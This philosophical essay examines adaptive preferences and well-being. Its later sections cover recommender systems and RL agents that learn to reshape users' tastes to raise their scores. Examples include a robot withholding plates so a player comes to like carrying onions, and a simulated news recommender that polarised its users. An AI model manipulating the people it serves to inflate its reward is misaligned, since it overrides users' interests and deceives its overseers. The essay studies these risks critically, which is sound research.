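Ben Colburn's more precise account, in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011), is that adaptation undermines autonomy because it works by covert influence, meaning that the person cannot be aware of what explains the preference. The fox has to think he is refusing the grapes on their merits. If he saw that he was refusing them because he couldn't reach them, he could hardly go on in the same way. But the runner with the ruined knee can know why she took up swimming and still enjoy it. Colburn can therefore explain why sour grapes differ from character planning,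 which Elster had trouble doing.

At least as Nussbaum describes her, Jayamma passes Colburn's test because she knew what limits she had adjusted to at the kiln. She could be equally clear about her work in the kitchen. She might say that her mother raised her to do it and that her husband would never have helped, and carry on without discomfort.

The test also seems wrong for well-being, though Colburn's subject was autonomy. A man may love his wife partly because she laughs like his mother, and might find it harder to love her if he noticed this. It would be odd to conclude that his marriage does him no good.

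Other philosophers ask whether a person endorses her own desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt contrasted two drug addicts who have the same craving. One hates it, while the other is glad to have it. A desire about one's own desires is a second-order desire, and the unwilling addict's craving is alien to him because he has a second-order desire to be rid of it. On this test Jayamma's preference is her own, because she wants to do the cooking and wants to be the sort of woman who wants to.

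But Jayamma's upbringing taught her both to have the preference and to approve of it. If the preference needs her endorsement before it counts as hers, the endorsement seems to need another endorsement, and so on without end. Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order desires are only more desires, so it is unclear why they should have special authority. Frankfurt's answer was that a person can commit herself so decisively to a desire that no further question arises. This stops the regress but doesn't help in Jayamma's case, because a thorough upbringing is very likely to produce decisive commitment.

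Requiring endorsement can even make a desire theory worse. Suppose that on some evenings Jayamma is fed up with the stove and ashamed of being fed up. On a simple desire theory, her irritation is some reason to think she is missing something, but we would have to ignore it if only endorsed desires counted. Marilyn Friedman argued in *Autonomy and the Split-Level Self* (1986) that a person's higher-order attitudes may be no more her own than the desires they condemn. That seems right about Jayamma, because her irritation may be the only one of her responses that nobody taught her.

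Gerald Dworkin tried to meet the difficulty in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) by requiring the reflection itself to be independent, so that hypnosis or manipulation would undermine it. This is sensible, but he then needs a way to tell which influences undermine reflection, and it is hard to tell whether having a conventional mother is one of them.

### Two upbringings

Imagine another girl, Lata, who grew up learning that husbands and wives share the housework, just as Jayamma grew up learning that wives do it. Both now live as they learned to, approve of themselves for it, and have never thought to question it. If autonomy depends only on how a person came by a preference and how she regards it, then either both women's preferences are autonomous or neither is. If neither is, Lata's happy marriage does her no good in this respect. If both are, Jayamma's acceptance of the housework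 counts in full. To disqualify only Jayamma's preference, a theorist would have to object to what she learned.

Natalie Stoljar argued in *Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition* (2000) that accounts of autonomy based only on how preferences are formed can't explain why preferences shaped by oppressive norms seem to lack autonomy, and that an account must also restrict what autonomous preferences can be for. This gives the verdict many people want about Jayamma, but it requires knowing which norms are oppressive, and therefore some view of what is worth wanting. Nussbaum thinks this is unavoidable, because any procedure that gives acceptable results will contain so many values that it "collapses, in effect, into a substantive good approach". Dorsey denies that a lack of autonomy distinguishes adaptive preferences from others.

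Subjectivists can do better by looking at how each woman was taught. Suppose Jayamma's mother slapped her for asking why her brothers never washed a pot, while Lata's mother answered her questions. We can identify that difference without deciding who ought to wash the pots, and a girl whose mother slapped her into believing in equality would fail the autonomy condition too. So autonomy can be specified without a theory of what is worth wanting, and the condition will cover many real cases, because people often use force or fear to teach others to accept very little.

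But Jayamma's mother might instead have been gentle, answered every question and won her daughter over. Jayamma would then know the facts, nobody would have bullied her, and her preference would be as much her own as Lata's is. A subjectivist would have to say that she loses nothing by doing all the cooking except some rest she would have liked. Some subjectivists will happily accept this, but they are then denying that she is badly off, so applying the filters has not changed their conclusion.

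## People who come to value a disability or a second-choice career

Some people plainly seem to lose little by adapting, even if it sounds complacent to say so of Jayamma, who does all the cooking. Dorsey describes a trumpet player who turns to the trombone and comes to prefer it. Suppose he switched because the only orchestra in his city needed a trombonist and had no place for a trumpeter, and that thirty years later he wouldn't switch back even if a trumpet place opened up. His preference is adaptive, because he would never have picked up a trombone if the orchestra had wanted him on the trumpet. Yet hardly anyone would say that he is badly off, or that a good concert benefits him less because of how he came to the instrument.

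Dorsey's other case is a diabetic who comes to see his illness as part of who he is. Suppose he once hated it, but now runs a support group, met his wife there, and sincerely says he wouldn't want to have been without it. This case is more troubling than the trombone case because diabetes can ruin a person's eyes and kidneys. A subjectivist can account for that harm, since the man would mind going blind. But his attachment to the life he has made as a diabetic doesn't look like a mistake that somebody ought to correct.

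Anyone who discounts Jayamma's contentment because it adapted to a limit has to discount these two men's contentment as well, or explain the difference.

### Refusing a cure

Disabled people who say that they would refuse a cure are a more disputed example. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) that the main accounts of adaptive preferences don't justify assuming, as many people do, that a deaf woman who says this is making the best of a bad situation. Elster's account would disqualify her preference, but also most other people's, because few preferences meet his conditions. Bovens asks whether a new preference is consistent with the rest of what the person wants, and many disabled people's preferences are. On a third account, which Barnes finds in Sen and Nussbaum, a preference is adaptive if limited options caused it and it is for something worse than the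 alternative. To apply this account to the deaf woman, we would first need a reason to think that being deaf is worse than hearing, which she disputes.

Barnes (2009), in *Disability, Minority, and Difference*, holds that a disability is in no way a sub-optimal feature, but that having one is still a harm in a restricted sense. A deaf woman may miss something by never hearing her son sing and still have as good a life as her neighbours, much as a man may miss something by being unable to carry a child.

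Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu object that this view can't explain why it is wrong to cause a disability. In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, Barnes answers that they misunderstand what the view commits her to. She could say that deafening an adult is wrong because it would wreck a life the person had built around hearing, even if deaf people do just as well. Forcing hearing on an adult who had built a life around signing would be wrong for the same reason. This explanation works less well for newborns, who haven't built such a life yet, and most people think that deafening a newborn would be at least as bad as deafening an adult.

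The difficulty of changing course also makes a refused cure weaker evidence. Suppose the deaf woman is forty, with a deaf husband and a job at a school for deaf children. Both of the futures she is comparing start from that life, so she could sensibly refuse even if she would have had a better life by hearing from birth. Still, some deaf adults actually decline cochlear implants that they could have, so they pass Elster's test of being free to do otherwise. But they may decline because of the surgery, or because implants tend to work less well for adults who were born deaf.

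A person deaf since birth who prefers to be deaf and a hearing person who is sure he would hate to be deaf both prefer the only life they know. Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, considers the two most common accounts of adaptive preferences, one based on autonomy and the other on well-being. He concludes that neither supports a blanket claim that disabled people misjudge their own lives.

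A society still has to provide for people who come to value a disability. *Disability, rationality, and justice* distinguishes preferences that are unreliable guides to a person's well-being from those that are unreliable guides to justice, and counts only the first kind as irrational. A wheelchair user may reasonably lose interest in a cinema that has no ramp, but her lack of interest is still a poor reason for the cinema not to build one.

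### How dialysis patients rate dialysis

People who have an illness usually rate life with it more highly than healthy people who imagine having it. *Whose Quality of Life?* (2003), by Peter Ubel, George Loewenstein and Christopher Jepson, reports ratings of life on kidney dialysis, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is full health. The general public rated life on dialysis at 0.39, and patients rated it at 0.56. By these ratings, ten years on dialysis are about as good as 3.9 healthy years to the public and 5.6 to patients.

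When dialysis patients say they are happier than healthy people expect, the patients might be overstating their happiness, or healthy people might be bad at imagining dialysis. Jason Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues investigated this in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005). They gave handheld computers to 49 patients and 49 matched healthy people, and for a week the devices prompted them at intervals to record their mood. Patients who want to sound brave about their lives as a whole have less reason to misreport how they feel at a given moment. The researchers found no evidence that the patients were less happy than the healthy participants, who had not foreseen this when they predicted how they would feel on dialysis. With only 49 pairs, the study could have missed a small difference in mood, but it is unlikely to have missed one as large as healthy people expect.

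The usual explanation is hedonic adaptation, the tendency of people's moods to return toward their usual level after a change for better or worse. It doesn't happen with every illness. OHE's *Adaptation to Health States* summarises research in which people who had lived longer with diabetes, asthma or migraine reported better health than the recently diagnosed. The research did not find this effect for depression or cancer.

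Health services use such ratings to compare treatments, so it matters whose they use. If ten years on dialysis count as 5.6 healthy years instead of 3.9, keeping patients alive on dialysis looks more worthwhile. But sparing someone ten years of dialysis then gains only 4.4 healthy years instead of 6.1, so preventing kidney failure looks less worthwhile. An official who wants to use the public's ratings needs a reason to set aside the patients' ratings, and might say the patients' preferences are adaptive.

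The philosopher Polly Mitchell (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences, Adapted Preferences*, argues that this is a confusion. Patients' preferences have adapted, but none of the main accounts of adaptive preferences implies that they are irrational. She thinks much of patients' adaptation is just the ordinary ability to respond to a changed environment. A patient who learns to do her accounts during the four hours on the machine isn't deceiving herself. Mitchell concludes that we shouldn't discount what patients prefer.

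This is convincing for the patient with the accounts, but less so for one who feels all right because she has forgotten what it was like to have energy. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues that adaptation is a range of quite different processes, so no single conclusion will fit all of them. *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation* likewise separates the elements of adaptation to explain why people feel torn about using patients' ratings.

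A patient who rates life on dialysis at 0.56 would give up more than four of her next ten years to be healthy. *Thinking about it*, which draws on 1,173 surveys in the United States, reports that people are often willing to give up much of their life expectancy to be rid of conditions they seem to have adapted to. Their answers are related to how often and how intensely they have negative thoughts about their health. So the patients' moods may have recovered while they still want very much to be well. A desire theorist can say that kidney failure is bad for them because it frustrates that desire, but the mismatch is more awkward for someone who measures well-being by mood.

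### Preferences that a person would keep

Unlike the dialysis patients, the trombonist really has stopped wanting the alternative. Bruckner's defence is meant for people like him. As Breakey quotes it, an adaptive preference is rational if the person who has it "would endorse it upon reflection". On this view, how she acquired the preference matters less than whether she could keep it autonomously. The trombonist can reflect on the vacancy that led him to the trombone and still love it, whereas the fox of the fable would realise on reflection that he has no evidence that the grapes are sour.

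Breakey's example of Amy supports looking at which preferences a person would keep. Amy's parents hoped to make a fortune from her tennis and forced her to practise relentlessly as a child. She is now an adult and free of them, and she still loves the game. Her parents behaved badly, but stopping her from playing would harm her.

Bruckner admits that he hasn't fully worked out what counts as reflection. People can reflect and still endorse circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. If reflection required full information about every alternative, the test would have all the problems of Railton's adviser. But a moderate amount of reflection won't distinguish Jayamma from the trombonist, because she could think about why she keeps her husband out of the kitchen and wholeheartedly endorse doing so.

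Bruckner can accept that. He even resists the view that somebody who sets her aims very low to avoid frustration is wasting her life. But a preference can be worth pursuing in a bad situation. A man in solitary confinement may come to love chess problems and endorse this on reflection. Solving them makes sense and does him good, but it doesn't follow that his life is going well. Bruckner's test identifies which preferences a person has reason to act on, and someone can pass it and still be badly off.

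The test can also mislead us about people who think they don't matter. Breakey describes people who still want things but have learned, from repeated failure or attacks on their self-esteem, not to see their wants as a reason for anyone to act. A woman who thinks this way might endorse eating last, though she still minds being hungry.

### Whether adaptation can be the fault

Dorsey takes no position on whether the usual examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, but denies that adaptation could be what makes them so. Any explanation would have to show why adaptive preferences are worse than the many preferences that people owe to their upbringing. A woman who loves cricket because her father took her to matches didn't choose to love it, but nobody doubts that watching it benefits her. The explanation would also have to show that adaptive preferences are bad because they are adaptive,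 and wouldn't be just as bad if they had formed in some other way.

One proposal, that adaptive preferences are for things that are objectively bad for the person, may explain what is wrong in Jayamma's case, but it gives adaptation no part in the explanation. A rich woman who could have had any kind of marriage might insist on doing all the housework because of her temperament. If sharing the work is good for people whatever they want, she is missing the same good as Jayamma, though her preference didn't adapt to any limit. The trombonist's preference did adapt, and he isn't missing anything that would appear on a sensible list of goods.

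Lack of autonomy doesn't distinguish adaptive preferences from those formed by upbringing. The orchestra's vacancy shaped the trombonist's taste without his planning it, but the cricket lover didn't plan her taste either. A stricter autonomy condition could exclude preferences that other people produced by force or fear. But the reason for excluding them would be the force or fear, not the adaptation. The same condition would exclude a boy's love of cricket if his father had beaten him into it, even if he could have played any sport.

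A more promising idea is that adaptive preferences are biased towards what is likely. How easily you can get something doesn't affect how good it would be to have, so someone who prefers the trombone because he can have it seems to be responding to an irrelevant fact. This does make adaptation matter, but the cricket lover is responding to an irrelevant fact too, because her father's enthusiasm doesn't make cricket any better. We would need to know why likelihood is a worse influence on a preference than a parent is. Likelihood is also sometimes relevant to what it makes sense to want. Breakey points out that a desire unlikely to be fulfilled brings disappointment and worry, and uses up time that could have gone on something else.

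Khader's mixed view requires both a failure to flourish and bad conditions for forming the preference, but only the failure to flourish seems to matter for well-being. If the rich woman who does all the housework is failing to flourish, she is badly off even though she formed her preference in comfort. If a woman in a refugee camp developed a harmless love of singing, her preference is fine despite the dreadful conditions. The conditions may still matter to people deciding whether to intervene, for whom Khader wrote her definition.

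Another possible answer is that the person reasons badly. Suppose the trombonist used to want to play the trumpet because he wanted an instrument that leads the orchestra. He now says that the trombone leads the orchestra, but he has quietly changed what he means by "leads". People who are making the best of things often make this mistake, but someone could also make it to please his father. In either case the mistake is about instruments, and it gives us little reason to think that his life is going badly.

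### Adaptation as a warning sign

The best answer to Dorsey may be that adaptation is a warning sign. An adaptive preference might be harmless in itself and still be evidence that something else is wrong.

If a worker could get only one job, her liking it is still evidence that it suits her, but it can be much weaker evidence than if she had many jobs to choose from. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that half of the workers in each group have jobs that suit them. Those with many options come to like a suitable job 90% of the time and an unsuitable one 30% of the time. If one of them likes her job, the chance that it suits her is 75%. Those with only one option also come to like a suitable job 90% of the time, but they come to like an unsuitable one 75% of the time, because they have to live with it. If one of them likes her job, the chance that it suits her is only about 55%.

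Dorsey can accept all this, but it assumes that a job can suit a worker or fail to suit her regardless of how she feels about it, so it makes most sense for people who treat attitudes as evidence of benefit. For a subjectivist, the warning has to be about the worker's other attitudes. She may be hiding a wish for different work, or she may be someone who would want it if she knew what it paid. An interviewer who learns that she had only one option should ask about both. If he asks carefully and finds no hidden wish and no mistake, a subjectivist has nothing further to be warned about.

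An objective theorist can often do without this warning sign. Asking whether a woman can read is a quicker way to find out if she lacks schooling than tracing the history of her preferences. The sign is most useful for goods that are hard to observe directly, such as friendship and self-respect.

Distrusting people's judgments because they have adapted can also leave us with worse evidence. An official who distrusts dialysis patients for this reason may turn to healthy people instead, but in the study by Riis and colleagues, the healthy participants were the ones who misjudged the patients' moods. Their lack of experience with dialysis is also a warning sign.

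### A better life that she never wanted

Some subjectivists don't look for anything wrong with adapted preferences. They can say that the deprived woman benefits when she gets what she wants, but that she would have been better off in a different life.

This reply can draw on Heathwood's *The Problem of Defective Desires* (2005), although most of his examples are of other kinds. Heathwood argues that a person's actual desires determine well-being, with no idealisation. Suppose you are thirsty and want to drink from a river that you don't know is polluted. Heathwood thinks that quenching your thirst is good for you in itself, as we can see by imagining that you die of something else a few minutes later. But drinking the water is bad for you all things considered, because the illness will frustrate many more desires than the drink satisfies. In general, something is bad for a person all things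 considered if her life would be worse for her with it than without it.

We can apply the same comparison to a woman whose village had no school and who never wanted one. Suppose she gets everything she wants each year, and the strengths of her satisfied desires add up to 12. With a school, she would have come to want novels, letters from her sister in the city and a clerk's job. She would have got many of these things and missed others, for a total of 17 (25 in satisfactions minus 8 in frustrations). The lack of a school therefore leaves her 5 a year worse off, though she doesn't mind it at all. The argument from adaptive preferences relies on the inference that a deprived person who is content is not badly off, and on this view that inference fails.

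Heathwood gives reasons to expect that people benefit more from satisfying richer desires. He imagines that he likes Muzak and mashed potatoes, while his twin likes Mozart and fine cooking. He may get bored with Muzak and have nothing else to want, whereas Mozart can hold his twin's interest for life. People also tend to want wonderful things more intensely than mediocre ones, so they gain more from getting them.

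This reply has sensible implications for what to change. Heathwood notes that someone who will never be able to afford the symphony is probably better off keeping his modest tastes. Likewise, teaching the woman to long for a school that nobody will build would make her life worse. She would benefit from a school together with the desire to use it. The reply also lets us distinguish the earlier cases without a list of goods. The trombonist probably loses little or nothing compared with a life on the trumpet, while political equality and a decent income would have opened up many satisfactions to Elster's feudal peasant.

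Heathwood's comparison also goes further than Baber's defence. Baber relied on what a woman would choose if she had better options, so she had trouble with women who would turn them down. Heathwood's comparison depends on what the woman would have come to want and get in the alternative life. Jayamma might refuse her husband's help today and still have been better off in a marriage where she had grown used to it.

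A drawback of the view is that her past wishes can't count against her present life. Heathwood requires a desire and its object to exist at the same time, so fame doesn't benefit a person who no longer wants it. If the woman longed for school at eight, she was worse off then for lacking it, but the wish has no bearing on her well-being at thirty if she no longer has it. It also doesn't matter that her family talked her out of it, because Heathwood thinks an objectionable origin isn't enough to make a desire defective. He says this even of a late-night craving for a vacuum haircutting machine, provided the buyer is still pleased with the machine when it arrives.

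The comparison then depends entirely on the totals, and strong enough desires for very little can still give the wrong result. If the satisfactions of the woman without a school added up to 20 instead of 12, the school would have made her life worse. Heathwood's points about boredom and intensity make this unlikely, but they only describe how people usually are. He would presumably accept the result in an exceptional case, since when he imagines the twins wanting Muzak and Mozart equally strongly for the same hour, he says that they are equally well off.

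Heathwood explains our reluctance to agree by noting that we also judge lives in other ways. In a case from John Rawls, a man wants only to count blades of grass. Heathwood thinks the man's life lacks excellence and may be one to pity, but that stopping him would harm him. This seems a fair description of the grass counter. It is less convincing for the woman without a school, because people who feel sorry for her mainly think she has missed something that would have been good for her, not that her life lacks excellence or dignity. A subjectivist has to say they are mistaken in her case, perhaps misled because women who lack schooling nearly always do lose by it.

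Adding up satisfactions also has the problem that Zinke's preference adjustment machine illustrates. In Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), someone offers to make you addicted to a drug that gives no pleasure. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for an injection, and you will always have plenty of the drug. If the total satisfaction of your desires is what counts, you should probably accept, but most people would refuse. It would be awkward for the subjectivist to ignore the new desires on the ground that you don't have them yet, because that would also mean ignoring the desires that an education would have given the woman without a school.

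Heathwood explains that a desire theorist can also judge a whole life by asking which life the person most wants to lead, instead of adding up satisfied desires. This handles the addiction case, since you don't want to lead an addict's life, however many desires it would satisfy. But the woman who is content with very little may well choose the life she has.

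## A recommender system that changes its user's tastes

Poverty, upbringing and chance changed people's desires in the cases so far. A recommender system, the software that picks the next song, video or post for a user, can change them too. Designers usually train it to score well on some sign of what users like, such as clicks or plays. It can raise its score by finding things a user already likes or by changing what she likes.

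Suppose a music service plays a listener one track per round. She values tracks of kind A at 6 and tracks of kind B at 2. Three rounds of B change her tastes, and from then on she values A at 1 and B at 9. Over ten rounds, playing only A is worth 60 to her. Playing only B is worth 3 × 2 + 7 × 9 = 69, if we value each track by her tastes at the time. A system that maximises this total will play B.

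For the first three rounds, changing her tastes gives her tracks worth 2 points instead of 6, which puts the total 12 points behind. Each later round adds 3 points more than it would have if her tastes had stayed the same, so the two options tie after seven rounds, and changing her tastes gives the higher total over any longer run. A system that looks only one round ahead compares 6 with 2 and plays A.

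During training, the system tries many sequences of tracks, and the training method reinforces the ones that end with higher totals. The system can therefore learn to change a user's tastes without anyone intending it and without having a concept of taste.

The listener's love of B may well be an adaptive preference, since she might never have acquired it if the service had kept offering her A. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a clearer example, in which a player and a robot make soup together in a computer game. The player can carry onions to the pot or deliver the finished soup, and he comes to enjoy whichever job he does more. Each soup needs three onions but only one delivery, so a player who loves carrying onions has more to enjoy. A robot that maximises his enjoyment could therefore block the plates until he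 gives up on delivering soup and learns to like carrying onions. Like Elster's fox, he would stop wanting what he could not have, but the robot would be keeping it from him because its score rises when he stops wanting it.

### Which tastes should count

When preferences change, a scoring standpoint is a choice of which preferences to judge an outcome by. By the listener's first tastes, ten rounds of A are worth 60 and ten rounds of B are worth 20. By the tastes she has after hearing B, ten rounds of A are worth 10 and ten rounds of B are worth 90. If each round of B is scored by her tastes at the time, the ten rounds are worth 69.

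The simplest form of subjectivism leaves open which number to use, because she could have either of two conflicting sets of attitudes. On Heathwood's desire theory, B is better for her by 9 points, because the theory counts only desires that she has when their objects arrive, so each track's value for her depends on her attitude to it at the time.

That may be right if she is now delighted with her music. But the answer would be the same if the service had changed her tastes because it had a large stock of cheap B tracks to use up. A desire theorist could add that she would hate to have been manipulated, and that this frustrated desire counts against B. It might count for a lot, but not if she is now perfectly happy with how she got her new tastes.

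The comparison of 69 with 60 also assumes that a point represents the same amount of enjoyment before and after the change. Perhaps new enthusiasts give higher ratings for the same enjoyment. If her later 9 represents no more enjoyment than her earlier 6, ten rounds of B total 6 + 7 × 6 = 48, which is less than A's 60.

More careful reporting won't necessarily help. A listener who knew how the service worked and dreaded becoming a fan of B could rate B at −20 instead of 2, which would lower B's total to 3. But once she was a fan, she could also rate B at 50, which would raise the total to 290. Carroll and colleagues describe the same escalation and compare it to strategic voting between a person's different selves.

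### If B is difficult music

B could be a stream of repetitive tracks that the service gets cheaply. It could also be late Beethoven quartets, which many people find difficult at first and love once they know them. Every number in the example would be the same in both cases, so a rule based only on the numbers has to treat the two services alike, though most people would call the first manipulative and the second educational.

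Carroll and colleagues make this argument with two cases. In the first, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He now rates being left alone at 10 and being shown the theories at −100. Once converted, he would rate being left alone at −100 and seeing more theories at 100. In the second case, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has energy she is glad of them and wants them even for the times when she is tired. Her ratings are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and would at least consider nudging Diana. No rule that depends only on the ratings and on how actions change them can do both. Nussbaum made much the same point with the trade union's videos.

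An economist might object that the listener's tastes never changed. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that people who listen to good music get better at enjoying it, while their underlying taste stays the same. On this view she always had a single preference, for A while unpractised and for B once practised. This is quite plausible for quartets, but we could equally say that Bob has become practised at enjoying conspiracy theories. Describing the change this way either leaves open which of his ratings to use, or tacitly assumes his ratings at the time, which favours converting him.

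A better objection is that the numbers leave out things that matter. The listener may have signed up for a course on quartets because she hoped to come to love them. Her first preferences would then include one about her future tastes, and scoring it would distinguish her from Bob. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that people in their model can't directly rate a change in their own preferences, and that letting them do so would help.

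It would help with people who ask to be changed. But plenty of people are grateful for an education they never asked for and would have refused at the time. And a man may join a cult because he hopes it will make him a new person, so even a wish to change doesn't guarantee the change is good for him.

### A model in which rewards change

Engineers usually describe a task like the music service's as a Markov decision process. The system is in some state *s*, takes an action *a*, and moves to a new state *s′* with a probability that depends on *s* and *a*. A reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) gives each step a number, and the system learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximizes the expected total. In ordinary use, the reward function never changes.

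Carroll and colleagues model changing preferences by adding a variable θ for the person's cognitive state. θ covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because the methods that learn what people like can't reliably separate the three. Each θ has its own reward function *R*<sub>θ</sub>, and the system's actions can affect the next θ as well as the next state. The listener has two possible values of θ, one for each set of tastes.

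They call a case normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. The listener's case is ambiguous because her first tastes favour playing A throughout and her later ones favour playing B throughout.

They also define a policy as influencing a person if her reward functions develop differently under it than they would have if the system had done nothing. This definition includes effects that nobody intended. Applying it requires knowing what doing nothing would be, which is hard to say for a service that has to play something.

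More generally, suppose a system can permanently change a person's tastes, and her average reward afterwards would be higher than the best average available without the change. If the system plans far enough ahead, every policy that maximises her total reward, scored each round by her tastes at the time, will change them. In the example the averages are 9 and 6, so changing her tastes would eventually give a higher total even if the transition were much more unpleasant. If the first three rounds of B were worth −100 each, the total would be higher from round 110 onwards.

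### Eight standards

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for what such a system should maximise. The table applies them to the listener over ten rounds, assuming that without the service she would keep playing A and her tastes would not change.

| Standard | What it counts | What it plays |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each round by her tastes in that round | B |
| Final reward | Every round by her tastes at the end | B |
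| Initial reward | Every round by her tastes at the start | A |
| Natural shifts | Each round by the tastes she would have had without the system | A |
| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but only policies that leave her tastes to develop as they would have anyway | A |
| Myopic | Only the next round, by her current tastes | A |
| Privileged | Every round by one chosen set of tastes, such as those of a fully informed listener | Depends on the set |
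| ParetoUD | Only policies at least as good as doing nothing by every set of tastes she could have; among these, one that can't be improved on by some tastes without a loss by others | A |

The first two standards allow the system to change her tastes whenever doing so increases the reward. Final reward is the more permissive of the two, because it ignores how much she disliked the first three rounds. Zinke's preference adjustment machine is an extreme version of the same idea.

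A system that always judges by a listener's first tastes can lock them in. In the soup game, a robot that scores everything by the player's original love of delivering soup has a reason to stop him from ever picking up an onion, in case he finds that he enjoys it. Likewise, if the listener already loves B when she joins the service, the system will play her B for ever, even if she later drifts back to A.

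Scoring outcomes by her first tastes can even push her away from them. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it. A system that scores his life by his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, however miserable he gets. A system that uses the natural-shifts standard does the same, because he would have kept the ambition if the system had left him alone.

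Looking only one round ahead prevents some kinds of influence and encourages others. A myopic system posts a misleading headline because it counts today's click but not the reader's loss of trust in the site tomorrow. This is one reason YouTube tried planning further ahead. But a system that plans further ahead may do better by changing the user's tastes, as the music service did. A myopic system can also change people by accident. If the listener had started with A at 5 and B at 6, the myopic system would have played B because she preferred it, and after three rounds she would have cared for nothing else.

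The constrained standard and ParetoUD are much safer. ParetoUD resembles a test by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who suggested that a nudge is probably acceptable if the person judges it beneficial both before and after it happens. But in the example, replacing an A with a B loses 4 points by the listener's first tastes, so ParetoUD rules out even one replacement, and a system that followed it would never teach her to love quartets. In Bob's and Diana's cases, both standards allow the system to do nothing.

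This caution is especially bad for people who have adapted to deprivation. Suppose somebody designs a reading tutor for the woman whose village had no school. She has no interest in reading, and the early lessons are tedious. The lessons are worse than nothing by her present preferences, so ParetoUD forbids them. The natural-shifts standard evaluates them using the preferences she would have had without the tutor, which are those of a woman who has never learned to read. A standard designed to protect her from manipulation would therefore also preserve her adapted preferences.

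That leaves the privileged standard, which can give the right answer in every case if someone picks the right preferences. Subjectivists who count idealised preferences propose one way of picking them, but Jayamma's case showed how hard this is without a view about what is good for her.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight standards can lead to unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their evidence is a handful of invented cases and their own judgments about them, which they invite readers to dispute. A few cases can refute the claim that a standard always works, but they don't show a designer how often it would fail. For example, a music service that used real-time reward might do very little harm if its users' tastes were hard to change. Carroll and colleagues are also cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wants are changing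 without a theory of how to do it.

### Earlier warnings and later work

The paper drew on several years of warnings about recommender systems. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), by David Krueger and colleagues, separated three claims that are easy to confuse. An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the system's score. It is revealed to a learner if the learner would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training. It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way. In the ten-round example, an incentive to play B is present but hidden from a learner that considers only the next round.

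A system's good behavior is weak evidence that it has no incentive to behave badly, because a weak or badly trained learner may fail to pursue an incentive that a better one would. Krueger and colleagues built test environments so simple that a learner could hardly miss an incentive once its training revealed it. They found that adding a layer of training that compares learners by their results could reveal an incentive that a short-sighted training method had hidden.

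Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender of political articles and trained it with Q-learning, a standard method for maximising long-term reward. It consistently learned to polarise the simulated users with its early recommendations, which made later articles on the same side do better. Kasirzadeh and Evans had built the users' tendency to become polarised into the simulation. Their result therefore shows that an ordinary method will find such an opportunity if there is one, but not whether real readers can be polarised this way.

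They also explain why a platform might not notice. Two students click on the same three articles about campus politics, one because she is interested in politics and the other because his friends are in the photographs. The platform has identical records for both students, though the same next article could affect them differently.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed predicting such changes before releasing a system. They trained a model on users' past choices to estimate how those users' tastes would develop under a new recommender. They then penalised the recommender for shifting tastes away from a course the researchers considered safe. One candidate for a safe course was how tastes would change if users saw random recommendations.

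In their simulation, a recommender without the penalty scored 7.49 by users' current tastes but −0.08 by their initial ones. With the penalty, it scored 5.28 by current tastes and 6.21 by initial ones. Whether that improvement is worth a drop of about 30% in the score by current tastes depends on the standpoint we choose. Random recommendations are also an odd model of how someone's tastes would change if left alone, since in real life she would hear music from friends, shops and the radio.

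*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) is about changing people's answers on purpose. Methods that learn from human choices have to assume how people choose, for instance that they prefer whichever clip of a robot collects more reward, or whichever shows the robot acting closest to the best it could have done. If people don't choose in the assumed way, the system learns the wrong thing, so designers can influence them to answer in a way that fits. This is meant to change only how people express their preferences, but a system that has only their answers can't detect whether the preferences have changed too.

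Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on the 2024 model but treat influence as unavoidable and not bad in itself. They cite research suggesting that people often construct preferences while choosing, so it is doubtful that a cautious designer has a fixed set of earlier tastes to protect. They want designers to govern how preferences develop, with requirements such as protection from manipulation and endorsement on reflection. These requirements at least use information that the listener's scores leave out. But a thorough enough change also leads the person to endorse it, as Jayamma's upbringing did, so requiring endorsement offers little protection by itself.

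### What feeds have done to real users

Whether recommender systems change people much is an empirical question, and the recent experiments have mostly been about politics.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a video site they built to look like YouTube. They slanted its recommendations to create filter bubbles, which show people mostly one side, and rabbit holes, which lead them to increasingly extreme videos. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, and then answered questions about their views. The more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes.

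This is good evidence that an evening of slanted videos doesn't make people extremists, but much weaker evidence about systems people use every day. In the music example, if changing the listener takes *k* rounds of B instead of three, it becomes the better strategy after 7*k*/3 rounds. With *k* = 300, that takes 700 rounds, or 35 days for someone who plays 20 tracks a day. A 23-minute experiment would find no effect, even though the long-run incentive to change the listener would still exist.

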